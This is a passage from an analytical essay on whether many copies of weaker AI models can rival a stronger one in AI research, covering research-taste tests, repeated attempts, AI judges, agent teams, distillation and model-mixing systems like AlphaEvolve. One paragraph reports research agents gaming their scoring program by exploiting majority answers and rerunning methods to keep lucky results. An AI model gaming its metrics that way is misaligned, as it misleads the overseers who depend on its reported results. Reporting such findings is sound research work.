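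Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers who ran the study say that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, which could have affected the design. But the AI reviewers' rejections make hostile grading an unlikely explanation for the result.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's test of research judgement gave a more favourable result. Anthropic found 129 moments in sessions from early 2026 when one of its researchers, using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which was given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview, released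 in April 2026, won 64%.

The test compares models with people at moments when the people are known to have chosen badly. A model with the same judgement as the researchers should win more than half the time, because it would not repeat their mistake in every case. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, so its judgement may well have been worse than theirs. Anthropic accepts that the comparison is not like for like and treats the rise in win rate between models as the important result. That rise is uncertain too, because with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. A Claude judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own.

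Choosing a next step in someone else's project is easier than deciding which new experiments deserve compute. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested models on the harder task. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Separate agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

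The models could propose worthwhile experiments, but they were not much good at picking the best of their own. The auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The models' favourites matched the auditors' more often than chance would predict, but Kanke could not show that these favourites were better than the experiment the model had written down first.

Stronger models still proposed better experiments. About three in five of the four larger models' experiments were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five for the two smaller models. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as the larger GPT-6.1 Sol's, but gave informative evidence only about half as often (38% against 74%). If M's model resembled GPT-6 Luna, many of its experiments would run correctly but be uninformative. Three AI auditors made all these judgements, and two of them were also among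 the models tested, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

### Why the tests disagree

Different models do not explain the conflict, because some of the same models appear in several tests.

| Model | TasteVal multiplier | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | Reviewers rejected both of its papers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | At most 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | Better next step than a person 51% of the time |

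Opus 4.8 was nearly as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal but failed on the open research questions in the shadow evaluations. One reason is that in TasteVal it got a score after each attempt, which showed whether it was getting closer, while in the shadow evaluations it had to decide what would count as an answer. This may not be the whole explanation, because hiding the score in TasteVal only about halved the multipliers. Even without a score, though, the Researcher still had a defined kind of solution to produce.

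The tests also have different criteria for success. A new combination of known methods can earn an excellent score on TasteVal, but Epoch AI wanted a new method as good as SDPO, and the conference reviewers wanted an original contribution. The human standards also differed, since TasteVal's experts worked for a median of 67 hours, while the researchers in the shadow evaluations had spent months on their questions.

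Some of the difference comes from how the agents worked. TasteVal's Researchers could not stop until their budget ran out, whereas the Opus 4.8 agents finished early with papers that had failed their own reviews. Developers can fairly easily make agents continue, but when Kirgis and colleagues restarted GPT-5.6 Sol each time it stopped early, its paper still had many of the same faults.

The poor results may already be somewhat out of date. Opus 5.5 has 2.7 times the multiplier of Opus 4.8, and nobody has reported a shadow evaluation of Opus 5.5. Kirgis and colleagues say Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which could explain some of its failure on InnovationEval.

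S's advantage depends mainly on how much of its research resembles TasteVal. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the shadow evaluations, argues that even a hundredfold speedup in some parts of research does little for the whole if other parts remain slow. Suppose S's model runs experiments eight times as fast as M's, but half of M's time on each project goes to choosing questions and interpreting results, and S is no faster at those tasks. S would then finish a project only about 1.8 times as fast as M, because 1 / (½ + ½ × ⅛) ≈ 1.8. If those tasks took only a tenth of M's time, S would be about 4.7 times as fast.

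## Can many attempts by a weaker model match a stronger one?

Developer M can give all ten copies the same problem, instead of dividing a project among them, and keep the best result. A model that usually fails can still produce a good answer this way if at least one attempt succeeds and M recognises which one did.

### The chance of one success

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt solves a problem. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

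1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance per attempt (*p*) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If S's model solves a problem half the time, M can match it with ten attempts by a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time. To match a 90% success rate with ten attempts, M's model needs to succeed about 21% of the time. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) drew attention to this effect. It found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising as a model made more attempts, but the accuracy of common methods for choosing among those attempts levelled off.

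The formula applies to one problem at a time, and a model's average score doesn't show how *p* varies between problems. Suppose two models each solve half of a test in one attempt. The first has a 50% chance on every problem, so ten attempts will solve about 99.9% of the test. The second solves the same half every time, so ten attempts will still solve only half.

Real models fall somewhere between these cases. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks from real code repositories. It solved 67.0% in one attempt. With eight attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0% of the tasks; with sixteen, the figure was 79.2%. If each attempt had an independent 67% chance of success on every task, eight attempts would have solved 99.99%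 of them.

The small model therefore could not solve about a fifth of the tasks, or could solve them only rarely. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell which, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would still fail all sixteen about 85% of the time. But the difference matters little in practice for a developer with ten copies to a rival's one.

### Runs that repeat the same mistake

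Nobody can tell in advance which forecast is correct, so forecasters usually average many of them. Averaging removes errors that vary from run to run but leaves errors that every run shares.

In the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models to predict which technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money, so no model could have learned the outcomes in training. In a follow-up with 26 projects, they ran each of four weaker models ten times and pooled the predictions. They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for guesswork.

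| Model | One run | Ten runs pooled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2-chat | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Grok-4-fast (non-reasoning) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The average change was about −0.01. A single run of the stronger GPT-5-high scored 0.69, well above every pooled result. With only 26 projects, the changes for individual models could all be due to chance, but nothing suggests that more runs would have closed the gap.

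Csaszar and colleagues explain this with a standard formula for the number of independent runs that *k* correlated runs are worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*q*),

where *q* is the correlation between any two runs. If *q* is 0.5, ten runs are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of runs is worth more than two. If *q* is 0.9, ten runs are worth only 1.1. They did not measure *q*, but think it is probably high, since runs of one model share the same training and differ only in the random choice of words.

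Different models might make more varied mistakes. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) pooled forecasts from twelve different models and found them about as accurate as a human crowd's in a forecasting tournament. In the Kickstarter contest, though, pooling the three best models gave a correlation of about 0.69, while the best one alone scored 0.74. M could add variety by running several models, but weaker ones may make the pooled forecast less accurate.

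### Recognising the right answer

When one attempt is right, M still has to identify it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used AI judges to choose among the small model's eight attempts at each SWE-bench task, without seeing the hidden tests that decide the score. Some judges read one proposed fix at a time and rejected bad ones. Others compared the remaining fixes in pairs, and the fix that won the most comparisons became the final answer. This raised the small model's score from 67.0% to 76.4%, just over three quarters of the gain possible with perfect judges, who would have reached 79.0%. On 89% of the tasks that the model still failed, none of the eight attempts was correct, so better judges could not have helped much.

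Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that judges can be quite weak as long as they are better than chance and their errors are independent. For example, if a judge picks the better of two answers 55% of the time, a majority of 101 independent votes would be right about 84% of the time. But votes from one model are unlikely to be independent, for the same reason that its forecasts aren't. If the judge has no information about which answer is right, more votes don't help. In another test, giving the judges access to the software repository raised the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%, even though the proposed fixes were the same.

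A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers is a bigger problem for a weak model than for a strong one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed in 2024 that an imperfect checker caps the accuracy of repeated attempts, however many the model makes. To see why, suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and a share *f* of wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until it gets an answer accepted. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is

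*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers (*f* = 5%), a model that succeeds half the time ends up with a correct answer 95% of the time, compared with 69% for a model that succeeds 10% of the time. The weaker model produces nine wrong answers for every correct one, and the checker accepts some of them. To reach 95%, it would need a checker that accepted only about 0.6% of wrong answers. The weaker model therefore needs a better checker than the stronger one, as well as more attempts.

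Extra attempts can make the chosen answer worse if the judge is bad enough. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) studied a mathematical model in which a judge picks the best of *k* answers. More answers always help when the judge's preferences are close to the truth, but when they are far from it, there is a best number of attempts, after which the chosen answer gets worse. This happens because a judge with more answers to choose from is more likely to find one with a flaw it mistakes for quality. They saw the same pattern when they tested small language models on school mathematics problems.

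### What does the same money buy?

A fair comparison must count the cost of all the attempts and of judging them. The small model's 76% on SWE-bench, reached with many attempts, cost about $1.10 a task. Opus 4.5, a much stronger Anthropic model when it came out in late 2025, scored 76.4% in one attempt at a reported $1.05. The scores and costs were almost the same, but the comparison is rough because the Opus figures came from an outside source with different settings. S could also let its own model try more than once, which would probably raise its score.

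Yang, Li and colleagues made a broader comparison in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (October 2026). They tested five cheaper models on 350 tasks. Each model could answer once, choose between two answers or plans, or use an AI judge to choose among more. Two of the models could also criticise and revise their own work. The stronger Opus 5.5 answered each task once. The table gives the most accurate result from any cheaper model, which in every case came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

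| Type of task | Opus 5.5, one attempt | Best cheaper result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60 tasks) | 95% at $0.10 a task | 87% at $0.18 (three answers and a judge) |
| Programming (100) | 93% at $0.03 | 99% at $0.01 (one attempt) |
| App workflows (160) | 92.5% at $0.10 | 51% at $0.02 (choice of two plans) |
| Terminal tasks (30) | 43% at $1.93 | 10% at $0.31 (one attempt) |

In mathematics, the extra answers improved on the 77% Flash had scored in one attempt, but Flash was still less accurate than Opus and now cost more. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, which is about half as much, Flash would have been slightly cheaper than Opus.

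Flash did best with a single attempt, so the programming result doesn't show that repeated attempts help. The tasks were also too easy to separate the two models. When Yang and colleagues installed a missing software library, six of Opus's seven failures disappeared and its score rose to 99%.

Programming did show how much the checker matters. Each of the five cheaper models wrote three programs for each of the 100 problems, making 500 sets of programs. In 457 sets, at least one program was correct. An AI judge submitted a correct program only 376 times, fewer than the 419 correct programs the models produced with one attempt per problem. Most of the loss occurred because the judge often failed to return a usable choice. Running the programs on the sample tests printed with each problem, and submitting the one that passed the most, gave 453 correct submissions and cost less.

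The workflow and terminal results look much worse for the cheaper models, but they don't measure repeated attempts. In these tasks an agent acts in apps or on a computer and can't always undo its actions, so the cheaper models compared several plans and carried out only one. Two of the models often failed before starting on a plan.

For the price of one Opus attempt, Flash could have made nearly five complete attempts at each workflow task, or six at each terminal task. The extra attempts might have helped, because Flash solved three terminal tasks without comparing plans and three different ones after comparing two plans, so its failures were partly bad luck. But a developer can only use repeated attempts if it can reset the environment each time and tell which attempt worked.

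### Teams that share their findings

In all these experiments, copies worked separately and a judge compared their results at the end. M's copies could also share discoveries as they work. If a problem takes five steps, a copy working alone has to complete all five. In a team, a copy that completes the second step can share its result, and all the copies can start on the third.

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents leave notes and code in a shared folder, with no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of agents matched four times as many agents working alone, and the advantage grew with team size. Teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could.

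This weakens the argument from *p* = 0. A copy with no chance of solving a whole problem may still have a fair chance at each step, so sharing can let copies solve problems that separate attempts cannot. A limit remains, because some step may be beyond every copy. In Park and colleagues' test with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, even the best result was solving about 8% of the benchmark.

Two of their other tasks were closer to research, and both had a clear score. One was to pack irregular shapes made of squares as tightly as possible. Four communicating copies of Opus 4.6 scored 0.922, against 0.893 for the best of four separate copies and 0.894 for the best previous result. The other was to compress a program that recognises handwritten digits without making it less accurate. Four communicating copies of GPT-5.6 Sol reduced it to 1,957 bytes, against 3,160 for the best of four separate copies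 and 2,461 for the best human solution. Park and colleagues warn that separate agents may do better when compute is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* varies team size from one agent to 33, which is fairly close to the experiment Trammell proposed for finding the limits of parallel research. But it varies team size only on puzzles, and its results on research-like tasks come from teams of four.

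Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found much more mixed results across 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. The best team beat a single agent by 80.8% on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is only a tendency, because the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in results.

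One reason Kim and colleagues' results differ from Park and colleagues' is that Kim and colleagues gave a team the same total compute as a single agent. Each member had less compute for its own work, and the team also used some on messages. That is the right test for a developer deciding how to divide a fixed compute budget. M's extra copies come with extra compute, so each copy would not have to work with less, but M would still use some compute on messages.

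Kim and colleagues also found that team structure affects how mistakes spread. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their work, errors grew 17.2-fold by the final output. A central agent that reviewed the others' work cut this to 4.4-fold. For M, this means setting aside some copies as reviewers, but reviewers that run the same model as the agents they check may miss the same mistakes.

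### Nine agents on an open problem

Anthropic's $18,000 project on an open problem in AI safety is one of the clearest cases of a team of agents doing real research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) describes how nine copies of Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which were often wrong. The copies worked on separate machines, shared findings on a forum and could send results to a scoring program as often as they liked.

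The score was the share of lost performance that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% without them would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 within five days. The comparison is uneven because the researchers were adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent their own. Still, several of the agents' ideas worked in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

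Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. In one, each agent was assigned a different research direction to start from. In the other, the agents chose their own and soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own answers. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. Both teams had the same model and number of agents, so the gain came from having the copies explore different approaches. M could do the same, but somebody has to come up with enough good directions, and while ten are easy to find for a problem like this one, finding ten thousand would be much harder.

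The agents also exploited the scoring. On a set of mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without solving the research problem. Some reran a method with different random settings and kept the luckiest result. Limiting the number of submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict.

A high score did not guarantee a useful method. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best ideas on Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect that they adapted the idea badly. They also suggest that thousands of agents could do months of research in hours, but they did not test this, since both of their teams had nine members.

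### Naam's case against swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that experiments like these give little reason to expect much from very large teams. He writes that adding agents speeds up research because they can work on many problems at once, but helps much less with solving harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Naam says the gains in real experiments are far below what forecasters assume when they predict that AI research will accelerate without limit. He thinks even billions of copies of today's models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs.

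If the quality of a model's attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, even if the attempts are independent and M can always tell which is best. If S's typical attempt is three standard deviations better than M's, M needs hundreds of attempts to match it. Returns diminish much more slowly if quality follows a power law instead.

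Naam also points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only about 60%. That is a small gain for so many more tokens if the number of experiments is what matters. But a shortage of chips for experiments would produce the same figures however good the agents were, and the extra tokens may have made each experiment better.

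The best counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the number of agents at about 10,000. The work wasn't routine, but the result doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed. A hundred copies of the same model might have been enough, while a weaker model might have failed with a million. OpenAI also could not rule out that the work had benefited from a researcher's private data. The result shows that a very capable model can work in a large swarm, but not that many attempts by a weaker model can match a stronger one.

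The team that solved a task no single agent could is smaller but more direct evidence against Naam, since the team and the single agents used the same model. Developers may also get better at running teams. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that many teams depend on elaborate instructions because their models learned to work alone, and that this was unlikely to last. If developers train agents to cooperate, today's experiments may underestimate what large teams can do. Naam accepts that the returns could change and that he has less experimental data than he would like.

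Even if Naam is right about hard problems, speed is very valuable to a laboratory. Much of AI research consists of problems that a competent copy can already solve, and M would solve them sooner.

### Where numbers help

Many attempts help most when a test is quick and hard to pass with a wrong answer, and the weaker model has some chance of success. For example, when the task is to speed up a piece of code, a computer can check in seconds that the new code gives the same output in less time. A failed attempt wastes little, and one success is enough. Formal proofs are similar, because a program can check every step. But even with a perfect checker, a weak model may still fail on most problems. On a set of hard formal proofs, Sunkaraneni and colleagues raised a model's success rate only from 19.5% to 25.0%, and at least one attempt was correct on just 32.3% of the problems.

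Many questions in AI research take a lot of compute to test. When ideas need training runs, a laboratory's experiment compute limits how many it can check. With ten times as many ideas as S but only five times the experiments, M would leave about half of its ideas untested. M could ask its model to choose the most promising ideas, but models did this poorly in Kanke's tests.

M could still come out ahead in this situation. In the same tests, about one in five of the smaller models' experiments was sound, valuable and new, compared with about three in five of the larger models'. If M and S had models like these, M's five experiments would yield about one worthwhile result on average, and S's single experiment about 0.6. This comparison counts all worthwhile results equally, but S's might be worth more.

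Extra attempts help less with work that nobody can score, such as choosing a research question or deciding what a surprising result means. On a task like the shadow evaluations, M could produce ten papers instead of one, but its model lacks the judgement to choose well among them.

A developer can't afford to repeat its largest training run ten times and keep the best model, so it has to decide in advance which methods to include. M's copies can help build and monitor the run, but they get only one attempt at that decision.

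## Should a developer run its largest model or a smaller distilled one?

A single developer faces the same choice between number and quality. After training a large model, it can distill a smaller one and run several copies of it on the chips that one copy of the large model needs. It can also run both models and divide the work between them, which S and M can't do with each other's models.

### How distillation works

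A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Suppose a passage reads "the run diverged because the learning rate was too high". Given the words before "high", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of "high", the only answer the text provides.

In distillation, the developer first runs a larger model, the teacher, over the same passage and records its probabilities, perhaps 85% for "high", 10% for "low" and 2% for "large". It then adjusts the weights of the smaller model, the student, to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. If the teacher gives token *a* the probability *p*ₐ and the student gives it *q*ₐ, training minimises

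−Σ *p*ₐ log *q*ₐ,

summed over the whole vocabulary. The student learns from one passage that "low" was plausible and "purple" was not, which ordinary training would teach only over many passages.

In a looser form of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. This needs only the teacher's outputs, so a company can also distill a rival's model this way.

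A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so a student with a tenth of the teacher's parameters needs about a tenth of the compute per token. The same chips can therefore run ten times as many copies at the same speed. If Developer S distilled its model to half the size, M's lead in copies would fall from 10:1 to 5:1.

### What the student loses

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with four of them on two sets of math problems, AIME and MATH, and a set of graduate-level science questions, GPQA. The figures in the column for copies come from applying the two-operations rule to the parameters each model uses per token.

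| Model | Parameters used per token | Copies on the same chips | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 1.2 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 2.6 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 5.3 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 25 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

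A developer could run 25 copies of the smallest model in place of one copy of R1, but on GPQA that model scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The 7-billion-parameter model scores only 4.5 points below R1 on MATH, but its error rate is 7.2% compared with R1's 2.7%, which matters a great deal in long tasks. If a piece of research took twenty steps, each as hard as a MATH problem, and any mistake ruined it, R1 would succeed 58% of the time and the distilled model 22%.

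R1 is now an old model, and better training might shrink these losses. But Epoch AI warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular tests, so benchmarks can understate the losses. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse than the full ones at recalling facts. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but most conversations are much easier than research. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

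In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied the losses more systematically, with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They fitted a formula that predicted the student's cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to within about 1%. The formula uses the student's size, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's own cross-entropy. The teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's cross-entropy.

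Improving the teacher model improves the distilled student only up to a point. Past that point, the student gets worse as the teacher improves, because it can no longer imitate the teacher well enough to benefit. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. A developer's largest model may therefore be the wrong teacher for its smallest one.

Running the teacher can also take more compute than training the student. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to adjust the weights. The teacher only makes predictions, so it takes about two per parameter. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, it uses about 20 operations for every 6 used to train the student. A developer can reduce the compute per student by storing the teacher's predictions and using them to train several students.

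Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only when two conditions hold: the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training compute stays below a threshold, which is higher for larger students. With enough compute, ordinary training produces a model at least as good. A developer that has already built a large model for research meets the first condition. These results concern predicting English web text, though, and a student could fall further behind its teacher in research ability than in cross-entropy.

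### What the cheaper models of 2026 cost

Developers now sell most of their models in several sizes. The table gives prices per million tokens for some recent models. The OpenAI prices come from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026), and the others come from Willison's *llm-gemini 0.37* (2026).

| Model | Input | Output |
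|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (from December 2026) | $4 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

For the price of one Astra token, a customer can buy five Sol tokens or a hundred Luna tokens. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to how many copies OpenAI could run on its own chips.

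Price per token can also be misleading, because a better model may need fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, compared Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, whose tokens cost 40% as much as Astra's at the time. On coding tasks done by agents, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol, cost about the same per task and scored two points higher. On a broader set of tests, the two scored the same, but Astra cost more because its lower token use did not make up for its higher price per token. Long agent tasks may favour the larger model more than short questions do, since an early mistake can waste thousands of tokens.

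The advantage of a large model can also be short-lived. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better* that GPT-6 Sol came out less than three weeks after Astra and outperformed Anthropic's Opus 5 at 9% of the cost in OpenAI's own tests. Opus 5 had slightly beaten the best human experts on TasteVal. If Sol's result carried over to research taste, a developer could soon run about ten times as many AI researchers at Opus 5's level for the same money.

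### Training longer to run more cheaply

A developer can also get a small, capable model without distillation by training it on far more text than usual. This takes more compute during training but saves compute on every token the model later produces. Busbridge and colleagues point out that running a language model over its lifetime typically takes much more compute than the main training run.

The best size for a given training budget comes from a standard formula for cross-entropy,

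*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is now the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the error that no model can remove. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. For a fixed training budget, the best model gets about 20 tokens per parameter.

To see how heavy use changes this, suppose that α and β are both 1/3, which is close to published estimates. Let *n* and *d* be the size and training tokens of a smaller model, relative to the model that is cheapest to train for a given quality. In that model, size and data contribute equally to the removable error, so a smaller model of the same quality must satisfy

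*n*^(−1/3) + *d*^(−1/3) = 2.

A model half the size of the full-size one needs about 2.5 times as much training text, so training it takes about 1.2 times as much compute (½ × 2.5). Let *R* be the compute needed to run the full-size model for all its work, divided by the compute needed to train it. If a smaller model is *n* times the size and needs *d* times as much text, then training it and running it for the same work takes *nd* + *nR* times the compute needed to train the full-size model.

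| Relative size | Training compute | Total if *R* = 1 | Total if *R* = 10 | Total if *R* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 101 |
| 1/2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 51 |
| 1/3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 35 |
| 1/4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 29 |
| 1/5 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 28 |

Of these sizes, the half-size model uses the least compute overall if running the model takes as much compute as training it, the third-size model if running takes ten times as much, and the fifth-size model if it takes a hundred times as much. A model an eighth of the size could never reach the same quality, however much text it was trained on, because its small size alone would cause all the permitted error.

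Internal research could easily push *R* above 10. In the earlier example, a 200-billion-parameter model runs as 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 4.8 trillion trillion operations, and running the copies for a year takes about 13 times as many. The developer could instead train a model a third of the size on 23 trillion tokens, rather than 4 trillion, and run 300,000 copies. The extra training would use as much compute as the fleet uses in about 26 days.

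However, the smaller model would take nearly twice as long to train on the same chips. If the developer expects to replace its model after three months, *R* falls to about 3.3, and the best size is a little under half. The developer would also need nearly six times as much good text. And two models with the same cross-entropy may differ in how well they do research, which depends heavily on later training by trial and error.

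### Why a developer might still choose weaker copies

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects a developer with fully automated research to run many copies of weaker models even if it could run fewer, better ones. One reason, given in Redwood's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, is that some work, such as labelling data or watching training runs for crashes, divides easily among copies and gains little from extra intelligence.

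Greenblatt's other reason is the length of training runs. If research is moving fast, a developer wants several generations of model in a year, so each run has to be short. Cutting runs from six months to six weeks on the same chips would leave each run with a quarter of the compute. Because the best model size and amount of training text grow together, the developer would train a model half the size on half the text. Each copy would need half as much compute to run, so the developer could run twice as many.

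The developer gets a somewhat weaker model now, but one that includes the latest discoveries and can help find the next ones. This is most attractive when algorithms are improving quickly. If progress comes mainly from size, frequent short runs could leave the developer with a series of mediocre models. Greenblatt presents smaller models as an intermediate step and calls the whole post speculative.

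Greenblatt guesses that automated researchers could work about twice as fast if they varied how much they thought or handed parts of a task to a cheaper, faster model.

### Strong models and cheap ones together

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for improving computer programs, is the best-documented example of combining stronger and weaker models. It starts with a simple program and a scoring function written by a person. A language model reads some of the better programs found so far and proposes changes. The system runs and scores each new program, then keeps the promising ones as starting points for the next round. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model, to produce many candidates and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to make occasional better suggestions.

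AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on a 1969 method for such matrices. It also sped up a program used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This speedup is a small step in the kind of AI research that M's copies would do.

Novikov and colleagues tested the value of mixing models by replacing the pair with a single small model on the matrix problem, and the results got significantly worse. They did not try the strong model, Pro, alone, so the test shows that adding Pro helped but not whether adding Flash did.

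*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares a strong model with one whose tokens cost 15 to 30 times less. On a fairly easy problem about inequalities, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls to reach a given score, so it still cost much less overall. Many runs with the cheapest model beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, constructing sets of points called Nikodym sets, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions.

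They also found that runs with only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one. They suggest that the cheap model's ideas were worse on average but made the search more varied. Cheap copies may therefore help even when few of their ideas are good.

The low cost of each test was important. AlphaEvolve gives every candidate a fixed amount of testing time, so doubling the number of model calls doubles the testing. That hardly matters when a test takes seconds on an ordinary processor. If each test were a training run, the extra testing could cost far more than the cheap model saved.

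The value of a strong model also depends on how much of a program it can change. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, rewrote single functions of 10 to 20 lines using millions of samples from small models, and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models.

Small models have since matched AlphaEvolve on some of its problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) used an open model with 30 billion parameters to search for the packing of 26 circles in a square with the largest sum of radii. It reached 2.63598, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. But when fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, the small model's result was about 2.5% worse than AlphaEvolve's. Replacing the small model with a mixture of Gemini models closed most of the gap.

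Newer systems divide the work between stronger and weaker models in different ways. *MadEvolve* (2026), which improves algorithms for cosmology, puts AlphaEvolve's mixture at about 80% Flash and 20% Pro. It adjusts its own mixture during a run, because cheap models are often good enough for early exploration, while already highly tuned code needs a stronger model. *AlgoEvolve* (2026), which searches for trading strategies, has Gemini Pro rewrite the instructions while Gemini Flash writes the programs. The program-writing model stayed the same throughout its tests, so better instructions from Pro could improve the results without a better model writing the programs.

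These mixtures save less money than the number of calls suggests. If a call to the strong model costs 30 times as much as a call to the weak one, and a fifth of calls go to the strong model, it still accounts for 88% of the spending on models. The commercial version of AlphaEvolve lets customers choose their own mixture, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* gives an example with 90% of calls going to a Flash model. But on October 26, 2026, Google changed the default from a Flash model alone to Gemini 4 Argon alone. Google later released Hydrogen, the cheapest Gemini 4 model, but kept Argon as the default.

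### A small model that directs a large one

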